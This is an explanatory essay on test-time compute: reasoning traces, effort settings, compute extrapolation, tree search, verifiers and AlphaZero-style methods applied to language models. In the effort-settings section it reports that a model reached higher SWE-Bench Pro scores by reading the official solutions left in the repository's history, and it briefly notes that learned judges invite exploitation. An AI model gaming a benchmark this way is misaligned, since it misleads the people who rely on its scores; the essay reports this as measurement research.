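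On easy puzzles, models without reasoning traces did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds of model scored almost zero. Near that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter traces, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or for a checkers puzzle hardly helped.

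Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat for three, so Apple had marked models wrong on impossible problems. Lawsen also argued that models had deliberately cut short very long lists of moves. One had written "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When he asked several models for a program that would print the moves for the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, they did so with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for precise figures.

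In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible puzzles and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the models still failed. With eight disks, the puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40, long before any length limit. Most models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

The Tower of Hanoi results look like a sudden collapse partly because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If every move carried the same risk of error, that would mean an error rate of about 0.7% per move. The same rate would give a success rate of 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten, so a steady error rate is enough to produce a steep drop. It doesn't explain everything, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks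 but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the output-length explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They requested only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position reached so far. Success still dropped at around eight disks, so answer length can't have been the only problem.

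Gemini usually solved the River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, even with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where far fewer sequences of moves lead to a solution. The number of moves is therefore a poor way to compare the difficulty of different puzzles, as Lawsen had also argued.

Apple's result still supports a narrower claim, that in mid-2025 reasoning models couldn't reliably carry out some long procedures step by step, even when they could have written a program to do them. GPT-5's 2,176 additions, reported a few months later, suggest that the limit was already rising, although a running total is simpler to track than the positions of a set of disks.

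### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

On Apple's easier puzzles, models often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. This wastes tokens and can lead to a wrong final answer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of code. It then has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

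With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. When asked to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the irrelevant mathematics and to about 80% with the irrelevant code. In the traces, models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the mathematical version and improved with longer reasoning on the code version, so the effect depends on the model.

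The largest drop is harder to interpret, since a model may write more because it is already confused. It came from a second test, in which the researchers let models decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. When the researchers asked R1 to reason for longer, its accuracy on the same task did not fall. On logic puzzles, Opus 4's longer answers were also less accurate, but asking it to reason for longer improved its accuracy. Opus 4's results on counting fruit are better evidence that longer reasoning reduces accuracy, because they got worse in both tests.

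Gema and colleagues built their tasks to expose failures, and they found that longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks. When predicting students' grades, longer reasoning led some models to rely on misleading factors, but a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

### Effort settings

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort settings for eight models on four benchmarks. Models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at "high" effort and 73 at "extra high", where it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at "high".

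Chance could account for much of this pattern, because Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per setting. If a model solves a task 80% of the time at both settings, it will succeed at the lower one and fail at the higher one in 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of comparisons. On a software benchmark with four runs per setting, higher effort still failed some tasks that lower effort solved, but at rates comparable to chance. Users can't count on the highest setting to solve everything that a lower one solves, but these reversals are not good evidence that extra reasoning does harm.

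The evidence of waste is stronger. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such a task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The number of calls to the model nearly doubled, and each call processed a longer record of the work so far. Switching reasoning off didn't always save money. GPT-5.6 Luna made four times as many calls without reasoning as at low effort and cost 4.6 times as much.

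Higher effort also changed how models solved tasks. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left the official solution in the software's version history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, the same as its low-effort score on the corrected version. Some other models still gained from more effort, such as Kimi K3, which rose from 54.5% at low effort to 70.5% at its highest setting.

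Reasoning can also replace action. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On tasks that required initiative, Kimi passed 52% of runs at its default setting and 27% at high effort. It wrote 26% more tokens at high effort but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89.

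In real-time tasks, the delay from longer reasoning can hurt performance. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested models on the video game League of Legends. OpenAI's Astra completed nine of 36 tasks at low effort and six at high effort, where its responses took more than twice as long. The difference is small, but none of the three models tested completed more tasks at a higher effort setting.

Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failure, if a reliable check is available. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17.4% less than always using the highest setting. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. On the benchmark with repeated runs, two attempts at extra high effort solved 79.9% of tasks for $6.04 each, while a low-effort attempt with an extra-high retry solved 76.8% for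 $3.80.

### Reasoning beyond the training budget

Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use traces up to some maximum length. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) asks whether more computation still helps beyond that maximum. A model trained with at most 100,000 tokens per task might stop improving at 100,000, or might keep improving at a million. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

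A few unusually long training tasks could distort this comparison. Tillman therefore defines the training budget N so that 99% of all training compute goes to tasks that use at most N each. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. To find the slope, one fits a curve f to the model's performance at budgets up to N and extends it to a larger budget C. The slope is the number p for which

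actual performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

A slope of 1 means the model keeps improving as the curve predicts, and a slope of 0 means it gains nothing beyond N. Suppose a model scores 40% at its training budget of 100,000 tokens, and the curve predicts 50% at a million. If it scores 46% at a million, it has gained six of the ten predicted points, so the slope is 0.6. If its score stops rising at two million tokens, the ceiling is 20.

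Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the past twelve months, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can rarely check this because developers don't publish how much computation each training task used.

Researchers can test open models more directly. *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran several of them on the 2025 AIME with up to 32,000 tokens, about one and a half to two times their training budgets, and found almost no gain between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. The paper then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on budgets of up to 16,000 tokens, using a method designed to encourage exploration within a trace. That model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, so its ceiling was at least twice its training budget.

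Their explanation is that a model can make several guesses within one trace and check each one. If the guesses are independent and the model always recognises a correct answer, the pass@k formula gives its chance of success, with k as the number of guesses in the trace. A 20% chance with one guess becomes 89% with ten. A longer trace raises the chance of success because one correct guess is enough, whereas LeCun's formula assumes that a single error ruins the answer, so the chance falls with length. If the model can't tell a correct guess from a wrong one, more guesses help little.

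Setlur and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A small model trained with a budget of 500 to 1,000 tokens made steady progress at 8 to 16 times that budget. On multiplication of long numbers, where the model was bad at checking its answers, 16 times the compute raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on solutions that included checks, it also improved beyond its training budget on multiplication. This is good evidence that checking matters, although those solutions came from a stronger model and may have taught other skills as well.

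The training algorithm also has to penalise failed attempts. When a short trace fails, reinforcement learning makes it less probable, and some of its probability moves to longer traces that include another check or guess. When the researchers removed this penalty, the model's answers became less varied, and at larger budgets it was more likely to repeat the same text over and over.

Training on hard problems with a small training budget teaches a model to commit to an answer too early, but a very large budget makes reinforcement learning less effective. Setlur and colleagues therefore increased both the budget and problem difficulty in stages.

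These experiments support Tillman's distinction, but their ceilings are far below the 1,000 to a million that he thinks possible. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* describes a plateau in progress, which can occur even without a ceiling because the hardest problems need so many guesses.

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, recent models were still improving on security tasks at 50 million tokens. Nobody outside the companies knows what budgets these models were trained with, so outsiders can't tell how much of this improvement is compute extrapolation.

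### Managing the context

The institute's models could work for this long because software kept their context short by summarising older parts. The context is the text that a model can draw on when it writes the next token. With summarising, a model can do a million tokens of work with no more than 100,000 in its context at any time. This avoids most of the compute that attention over very long texts would need, and it keeps the context within the lengths that the model has trained on.

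Removing old text from a model's context can also improve accuracy. Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning traces were less affected by their earlier mistakes when software removed previous turns. Tillman expects better context management to make performance improve faster with added compute and reach a higher maximum.

If a summary leaves out a failed approach, the model may try it again, and if the summary includes a wrong result, later work will build on it. Some errors are not caused by a long context. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player only needs to know the current position of the disks, and Gemini received it at the start of every request. It still failed at around eight disks because it made mistakes within the next few moves.

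## Search with branches and evaluation

A chess program can play out alternative moves and compare the results before choosing one. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, did this with alpha-beta search. It searched many lines of play, scored the position at the end of each, and worked backwards, assuming both players would choose their best moves. Once it found a reply that refuted a move, it could skip the other replies to that move. The scores came from hand-designed features, such as the number of pieces and the safety of the king.

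In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) replaced both the hand-designed scores and alpha-beta search. Their program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) and learned everything else by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's final result (a value function).

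### One round of AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. In training it ran 800 rounds for every move it played. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a round into four phases:

1. **Select:** starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
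2. **Expand:** it adds that position to the tree.
3. **Evaluate:** the network estimates the result from the new position and gives a probability for each move there. If the game is over, the rules supply the result instead.
4. **Back up:** the program adds this result to the running average of every move on the path, and adds one to each move's visit count.

The score used for selection is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N),

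where Q is the average result of the rounds that went through this move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and "total visits" counts the tries of all moves from the same position. The constant c sets how much the search explores. Suppose that c is 1.25, that a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and that the search has made 100 visits from the current position.

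| Move | P | N | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 70 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.3 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.72 |

The next round tries C because the search has hardly explored it, even though its average result is the worst. If that round returns 0.2, C's score falls to just under 0.65 and the search moves on to B. The search still retries a move that looked bad at first, but less often as poor results accumulate.

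The constant c also grows slowly, so that very long searches keep exploring. With the settings in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020), c starts at 2.5 (for results between −1 and 1), reaches 2.54 after 800 visits and is about 6.4 after a million.

After the last round, AlphaZero chooses its move by visit count. During training, the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits and the result of the game. The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone, so the network improves by imitating it, and the improved network then guides a better search.

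In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It examined 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and its playing strength rose faster with added thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero benefits from averaging its evaluations over many positions, because errors tend to cancel. Stockfish's alpha-beta search passes the most extreme scores back up the tree, so one badly misjudged position can decide the move.

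### What the search depends on

AlphaZero had exact rules for computing the next position, a trained value function, and an unambiguous result at the end of each game. A Go board has 361 points and a full game can last 300 moves, which gives roughly 361³⁰⁰ possible games if one ignores captures and filled points. If the value function gives a good estimate of who is winning, the search can stop after a few moves. Training on the results of finished games corrects that estimate.

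Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, tested how much search depends on having the exact rules. Their program, MuZero, learned to predict the consequences of moves and used those predictions in the search tree instead of the rules. In Go, it matched a search that used the exact rules. It had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move and kept improving when given up to 10 seconds, a 100-fold extrapolation in compute.

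MuZero trained with 50 rounds of search per move on 57 Atari video games. Its scores rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at about 100 rounds, probably because its predictions were less accurate on these games. So a search can work without exact rules if its model predicts the next state very well, but more computation does not make up for a poor model.

### Ten times the training or fifteen times the search

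In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones (2021) trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards of several sizes and found that results on small boards predicted how performance would scale with compute on larger ones. He also varied how much the trained programs searched during play. On a 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed only about a fifteenth as much search to play equally well, down to a minimum of one evaluated position.

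Jones's result is one of the two sources for Ord's estimate that 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Jones's own rate, 15 times more test-time compute for each tenfold increase in pretraining, gives 15 × 15, or 225 times. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord uses a looser range, in which ten times more inference is worth between three and ten times more pretraining. Jones's figure of seven is within that range.

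Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* repeated and extended the Hex experiments, and found that the rate at which search could replace training depended on how well the programs played. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training. Strong programs needed only about five times as much, because a larger network alone could not reach perfect play and some search became necessary.

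MIRI reports a comparable figure for language models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. One model needed 1.6 million tokens to match what a model with ten times its training compute achieved with 111,300, a factor of 14. (MIRI describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25.)

| Evidence | Replaces 10× training | Replaces 100× training |
|---|---|---|
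| Hex, Jones's rate | 15× | 225× |
| Hex replication, weak play | 40× | 1,600× |
| Hex replication, strong play | 5× | 25× |
| GPQA Diamond, tokens | 14× | 200× |
| Ord's rate | 32× | 1,000× |

The last column extrapolates each rate beyond the Hex data. In the replication, at most about a 40-fold change in either kind of compute could be traded at any one level of play. The GPQA figure also counts tokens rather than operations, and a model with more training compute usually has more parameters, so it needs more operations per token.

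Ord's figure is therefore within the range of the evidence, but towards the high end. He squares it to estimate the reinforcement learning needed, which magnifies the difference. At Jones's rate, a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning, rather than a million times more. That would still be far too much to be practical, so Ord's conclusion holds.

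### Sampling whole answers

The simplest way to add evaluation to a language model is to sample several answers in parallel and check them with a verifier, which needs no search tree. Brown and colleagues found that this could make a weak model cheaper to use than a strong one. On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11 in total. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

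They also found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt often follows the curve

share solved ≈ exp(a × kᵇ),

where k is the number of attempts and a and b are numbers fitted to the data, both negative when the share rises towards 100%. The curve made it possible to predict the gains from further sampling, though it fitted some tasks badly. Sampling also failed completely in some cases. A family of models called Pythia, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts each.

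On competition mathematics, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems in 100 attempts and to 98.4% in 10,000. When majority voting or a learned scoring model was used to pick the answer, the highest accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, so these methods missed nearly all of the new correct answers.

Search produces real gains when a program can check the answer. Software tests come close to exact verification but do not achieve it. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite samples, excluded 34 of the 300 issues because their tests do not always give the same verdict on the same answer.

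### What false acceptances cost

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, the model will produce about 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones, and the verifier will accept about 99 of the wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers will be correct, and more sampling will not change that proportion.

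If the system submits the first answer that the verifier accepts, its chance of being right is:

| Attempts | No false acceptances | 0.1% of wrong answers accepted | 1% of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 44% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91% | 50% |

With ten attempts, the quality of the verifier hardly matters. With 1,000, it decides the result. The upper limit is

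p / (p + f × (1 − p)),

where p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. If the problem is 100 times harder, so that p is 0.01%, even the better verifier in the table gives a limit of only 9%. To keep the same limit on harder problems, a developer has to reduce f roughly in proportion to p. This is a serious obstacle, because people turn to large amounts of sampling precisely when correct answers are rare.

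The calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. A system that instead submits the highest-scoring answer can get worse with more sampling, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the verifier scores too highly. Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI found this in 2021 on grade-school math problems, where accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell.

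### Judging unfinished answers

Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) searches through partial solutions, using GPT-4 to propose and judge the steps. The method's best-known test was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed several next operations and judged whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, and the search kept the five most promising states.

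Tree search solved 74% of the Game of 24 puzzles, while a single chain of thought solved 4%. Much of that gap came from the extra computation, because at least one of 100 independent chains was right on 49% of the puzzles, for a similar number of tokens. Tree search still did considerably better, but the Game of 24 suits it unusually well. The numbers left over describe the position completely, whereas a half-finished mathematical argument is much harder to judge.

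Researchers have therefore trained separate models as judges. An outcome verifier scores a finished solution, and a step-scoring verifier, or process reward model, scores each step. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained a step-scoring verifier on about 800,000 human judgements of single steps. When it chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, 78.2% of its choices were correct, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority voting. This is good evidence that step scores help in choosing among finished solutions. A search guided by step scores depends more on their accuracy, because any wrong score can change what the model writes next.

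Snell and colleagues found signs of this problem in experiments with PaLM 2. Beam search, which keeps the best-scoring partial solutions at each step, beat choosing among complete samples when the compute budget was small. With a large budget, its advantage shrank and often reversed, because the search began to find steps that scored well but weren't good.

Monte Carlo tree search can also use a language model in place of AlphaZero's network. The text written so far serves as the position, and the next step of reasoning serves as the move. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems. In mathematics, the systems typically run 16 to 128 rounds per question, far fewer than AlphaZero's 800 per move.

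The survey reports that tree search achieves gains of 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in fields with reliable checks, such as mathematics and programming. In greedy decoding, the model writes a single answer and always picks the most probable token. Tree search uses many times more computation, so these gains do not show that it beats spending the same computation on independent samples or one longer trace. The survey recommends that researchers report computation in a standard way.

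### Why AlphaZero's formula fits language badly

Adding a step to a text gives an exact next state, so language seems to meet AlphaZero's first condition. But this rule for the next state doesn't show whether the reasoning holds, because it allows wrong inferences, whereas a legal chess move always leads to a valid position.

The number of possible moves is another difficulty. Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, points out in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* that a language model will almost never sample the same step twice. If a step has 20 tokens and each token has only ten plausible choices, there are 10²⁰ possible steps. The visit counts in AlphaZero's formula would then rarely exceed one. A system can sample a few steps at each point and search only among those, but it will miss any solution that begins with a step outside the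 sample.

Jang also suspects that the formula would favour obvious steps that are correct but do not help solve the problem. He does not rule out that some form of forward search will return, particularly in mathematics, where one can often tell that a path has failed.

### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek-AI tried both step-scoring verifiers and tree search while developing R1, and its paper lists them as unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons for abandoning step scores:

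- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unreliable, and human labelling cannot be scaled up.
- As with R1-Zero, a learned judge invites exploitation, and retraining it takes more computing resources and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek-AI followed AlphaZero more closely in its tree search. The model marked each step of its answers, a value model guided a search through those steps, and both models then trained on the answers the search found. The company hoped that each repetition of this cycle would improve both the model and the search.

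Text generation has far more possible continuations than chess, so DeepSeek-AI limited how many the search could try from each point. The search then tended to settle on local optima. The value model, which guides every step of the search, was the larger problem. AlphaGo became stronger because its value function kept improving, but DeepSeek-AI could not reproduce that improvement for text.

Small error rates compound here too. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good steps, and the system drops any line with a rejected step, a correct line of 20 steps has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of surviving. Having several correct lines raises the chance that one survives, but hard problems tend to have few.

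Both methods failed mainly as ways to train a model. DeepSeek-AI says that step scores are useful for ranking answers or guiding a search, though it found the benefit small for the added computation. It also says that tree search can improve answers when a good value model already exists. It published no numerical results for either attempt, so outsiders cannot tell how close they came to working. R1's success shows that a developer can train a strong reasoning model without search, but it does not show that search cannot work.

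### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal mathematics provides the reliable checks that ordinary language lacks. In Lean, a person or program builds a proof from short commands called tactics, such as one that starts a proof by induction. Lean carries out each tactic and returns either an error or an exact statement of what remains to be proved. When nothing remains, the proof is correct. For practical purposes, the false acceptance rate is zero, so the system can sample as many attempts as its compute allows. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

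Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, applied AlphaZero's method in this setting. A network proposes tactics and estimates how promising each unfinished proof is, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try. Some tactics split a goal into several smaller ones that must all be proved, so the search must score such a branch by its hardest goal. AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove millions of formal statements, with Lean checking the proofs.

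At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry system, solved a fourth. Their combined 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. People first translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

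AlphaProof's result is the best evidence that AlphaZero's approach carries over to reasoning, but it does not show how much the tree search contributed. AlphaProof also generated variations of each contest problem and trained on them until it found a solution, so part of the computation went into changing the network. A year later, reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level with proofs written in ordinary language, within the contest's time limit. Solving problems of this difficulty evidently did not require an exact verifier during the contest.

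Exact checking changes how much inference compute is useful. In 2023 Epoch AI estimated that for most language tasks, one could usefully multiply inference compute by 10 to 100 and reduce training compute by about a factor of ten. Where answers are easy to check and failures have minor consequences, it estimated that one could use 100,000 to a million times more inference compute in exchange for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. It had seen tradeoffs of that size only in programming and formal proofs.

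### Faster trees and branches that share findings

Much of the recent work on search tries to reduce waiting. Each round of a tree search uses the results of earlier rounds, so the rounds cannot simply run at the same time. In *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) run several rounds at once and count each unfinished round as a visit. This lowers the score that AlphaZero's formula gives to a branch already being explored, so the rounds spread out across branches.

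They also stop a search that seems hopeless. Their system scores a solution by multiplying the scores of its steps, none of which can exceed 1, so a solution cannot score higher than its worst step. If every open branch ends in a step that scores below the acceptance threshold, no continuation can pass. This strict test ended only about 5% of searches on a set of 500 mathematics problems, so they relaxed it by ignoring branches with a poor first step.

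Compared with ordinary tree search, the system cut the time within which 99% of requests finished by a factor of up to 2.83 and handled up to 2.44 times as many requests, with no loss of accuracy. In the same paper, tree search was slightly more accurate than beam search and used fewer tokens. These efficiency gains are useful, but they do not raise the limit that the verifier sets, because the search still loses correct solutions that the verifier scores badly. The models, from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, were also older than the current reasoning models.

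*Share More, Search Less* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from parallel sampling instead. When a model generates 64 separate reasoning traces for the same problem, the traces increasingly repeat findings that already appear in others. In a preliminary test, the researchers collected these findings and gave most of them to the model at the start, and the average trace shrank from about 26,700 tokens to about 12,000.

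Collaborative Parallel Thinking shares findings among reasoning traces while they are still running. After every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts short findings from each trace, such as an intermediate result or a counterexample. Software removes duplicates and makes the rest available to every trace. The method has no verifier or value function, so wrong findings can spread as easily as right ones.

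Of three starting points for sharing, the most accurate was after the rate of new findings had fallen to 40% of its initial level. With 64 traces from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, average accuracy per trace on problems from a 2024 contest was 58.4% at that point, 53.1% when sharing began almost from the start, and 53.9% when it began after the rate had fallen to 30%. On the 2025 contest, the corresponding figures were 66.8%, 63.4% and 59.7%. Early sharing probably makes the traces too similar, while late sharing leaves them to repeat each other's work.

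Across several mathematics contests, the method was more accurate than three other parallel methods given the same waiting time. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with tree search, which they considered too slow. They measured time on eight GPUs, and a single trace would have left much of their capacity idle, so the comparison favours methods that run many traces at once. It still shows that parallel attempts can do better when they exchange results. Exchanging results removes one of the main weaknesses of independent sampling, which needs a lot of compute to replace a long trace when each step depends on the last.

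## Whether a reasoning trace is a form of search

In AlphaZero, ordinary software stores the search tree and selects where to search next. A reasoning model has only its own text to work with. It may propose a step, find a problem with it, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Researchers disagree about whether this is search.

On one view, a reasoning trace is a search tree written out as a sequence. Depth-first search also works on one state at a time, and a log of it would consist of steps forward, dead ends and returns to earlier states. The model can attend to everything it has written, so the text serves as its memory. The model may also have an advantage over a standard search program, because a discovery on one branch can influence what it tries on another.

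The opposing view is that a trace lacks three things that make search work. It has no explicit frontier, the list of states generated but not yet explored. Its evaluations are unreliable because the model judges its own work in passing, and it visits too few states. The tree-search survey by Wei and colleagues likewise contrasts methods that maintain a frontier with most chains of thought, which follow a single path.

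A reasoning trace could count as search if search means generating alternatives, evaluating them and using the evaluations to decide what to explore next. But the wording of a trace isn't enough to show that the model is searching, because a trace can read like a search even if the model makes little use of most of it.

Transformers can write out a search. Mirtaheri and colleagues' small models did so on graphs, and several groups have trained models on records of searches. According to *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), Stream of Search trained models on written-out depth-first and breadth-first searches, and ASTRO turned Monte Carlo tree searches into traces with reflection and recovery. The dispute is mostly about models that learned to write this way from human text and reinforcement learning.

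### How many states fit into a trace

A problem with ten choices at each of six moves has a million (10⁶) possible endings. If a model writes 50 tokens about each state, a trace of 100,000 tokens covers 2,000 states. AlphaZero could examine that many chess positions in a fortieth of a second. A trace of this length is enough to cover every sequence of up to three moves (10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 states), but not every sequence of four. A trace ten times as long would extend this by only one move.

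But AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions, so a search can succeed with fewer states if it chooses them well. If a model can dismiss seven of the ten choices at every move without writing about them, 3⁶, or 729, endings remain. The whole tree has 1,092 states and takes about 55,000 tokens. If the model can dismiss only five of the ten, the tree has about 19,500 states and takes almost a million tokens. Whether a trace is long enough therefore depends mostly on how good the model's first guesses are.

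### How people find a chess combination

People also solve hard problems without checking every possibility. Suppose Black is behind in material and short of time in a chess game. Black has a rook and a bishop aimed at the pawn in front of White's king, but Black's other rook blocks the bishop. White is about to close the first rook's file, so Black has to act at once.

Moving the blocking rook opens the bishop's line, but after most rook moves White can give check with the queen and then close the file. Only three rook moves prevent this. One of them still lets White escape by giving up the queen for a rook and a bishop, so Black chooses another, which sacrifices the rook. Later, Black needs to stop the white queen from blocking a check on one particular square. Only one move does this, and it leads to mate.

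At each point the player identifies a requirement and then looks for moves that meet it. Constraint solvers work in a similar way. They rule out whole groups of possibilities at once, and can often handle far larger problems than general search programs.

The example weakens the objection that traces visit too few states, because good human reasoning also visits few states. It also weakens the analogy with AlphaZero. If a model mostly reasons from constraints, there is no particular reason to expect its accuracy to rise with extra time as AlphaZero's strength did.

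One could reply that the player did search, but with very good pruning. He considered alternatives, anticipated replies and rejected moves, much as alpha-beta search does. People may also forget moves they instantly rejected. A player's account of one game is weak evidence of how much he searched, so it helps to measure the amount of search over many games.

### Search trees from four-in-a-row

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, did this for language models. In their version of four-in-a-row, two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers held a tournament among 27 models and analysed 9,696 traces from the 14 that showed their full reasoning. GPT-5 turned each trace into a tree of the moves the model had considered, the replies it expected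 to each, and so on. The researchers checked GPT-5's work against trees people had made by hand.

The models looked ahead 1.8 moves on average, counting both players' moves, and the model that searched deepest averaged 3.5. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, with experts looking further. That research inferred people's searches from the moves they played, so part of the gap may come from the difference in method.

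Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. The number of first moves a model considered predicted its win rate, and depth did not improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for breadth. This is weak evidence that depth doesn't matter, because there were only 14 models and breadth and depth tended to rise together across them.

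The researchers then asked how the trees influenced the choice of move. Suppose move A leads to a position worth 5 points, but the opponent's best reply reduces it to −3. Move B leads to a position worth 3 points, and the best reply reduces it to 2. A player who passes the values of later positions back up the tree chooses B, while a short-sighted player chooses A.

The short-sighted rule predicted every language model's moves better than the full-tree rule did. When only one rule was right, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The researchers also fitted a rule that could give later positions any weight between those used by the two rules, and the fitted weight was near zero. The full-tree rule predicts people's moves better.

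They also removed parts of the traces of three models and had each model choose again:

| Text removed from the trace | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0–2% |
| The final decision and the largest rejected branch | 0–1% |
| The final decision and the whole chosen branch | 32–60% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs on the move itself | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that look further ahead | 2–4% |

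The text about the chosen move clearly influenced the decision, but removing the paragraphs that looked further ahead made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the models did not need those paragraphs to choose a move. It is weaker evidence that looking ahead was useless, because a paragraph about the move itself may contain a verdict that the model reached by looking ahead. The scoring formula also counts unblocked rows of two and three, which probably captures much of what a short look ahead would reveal.

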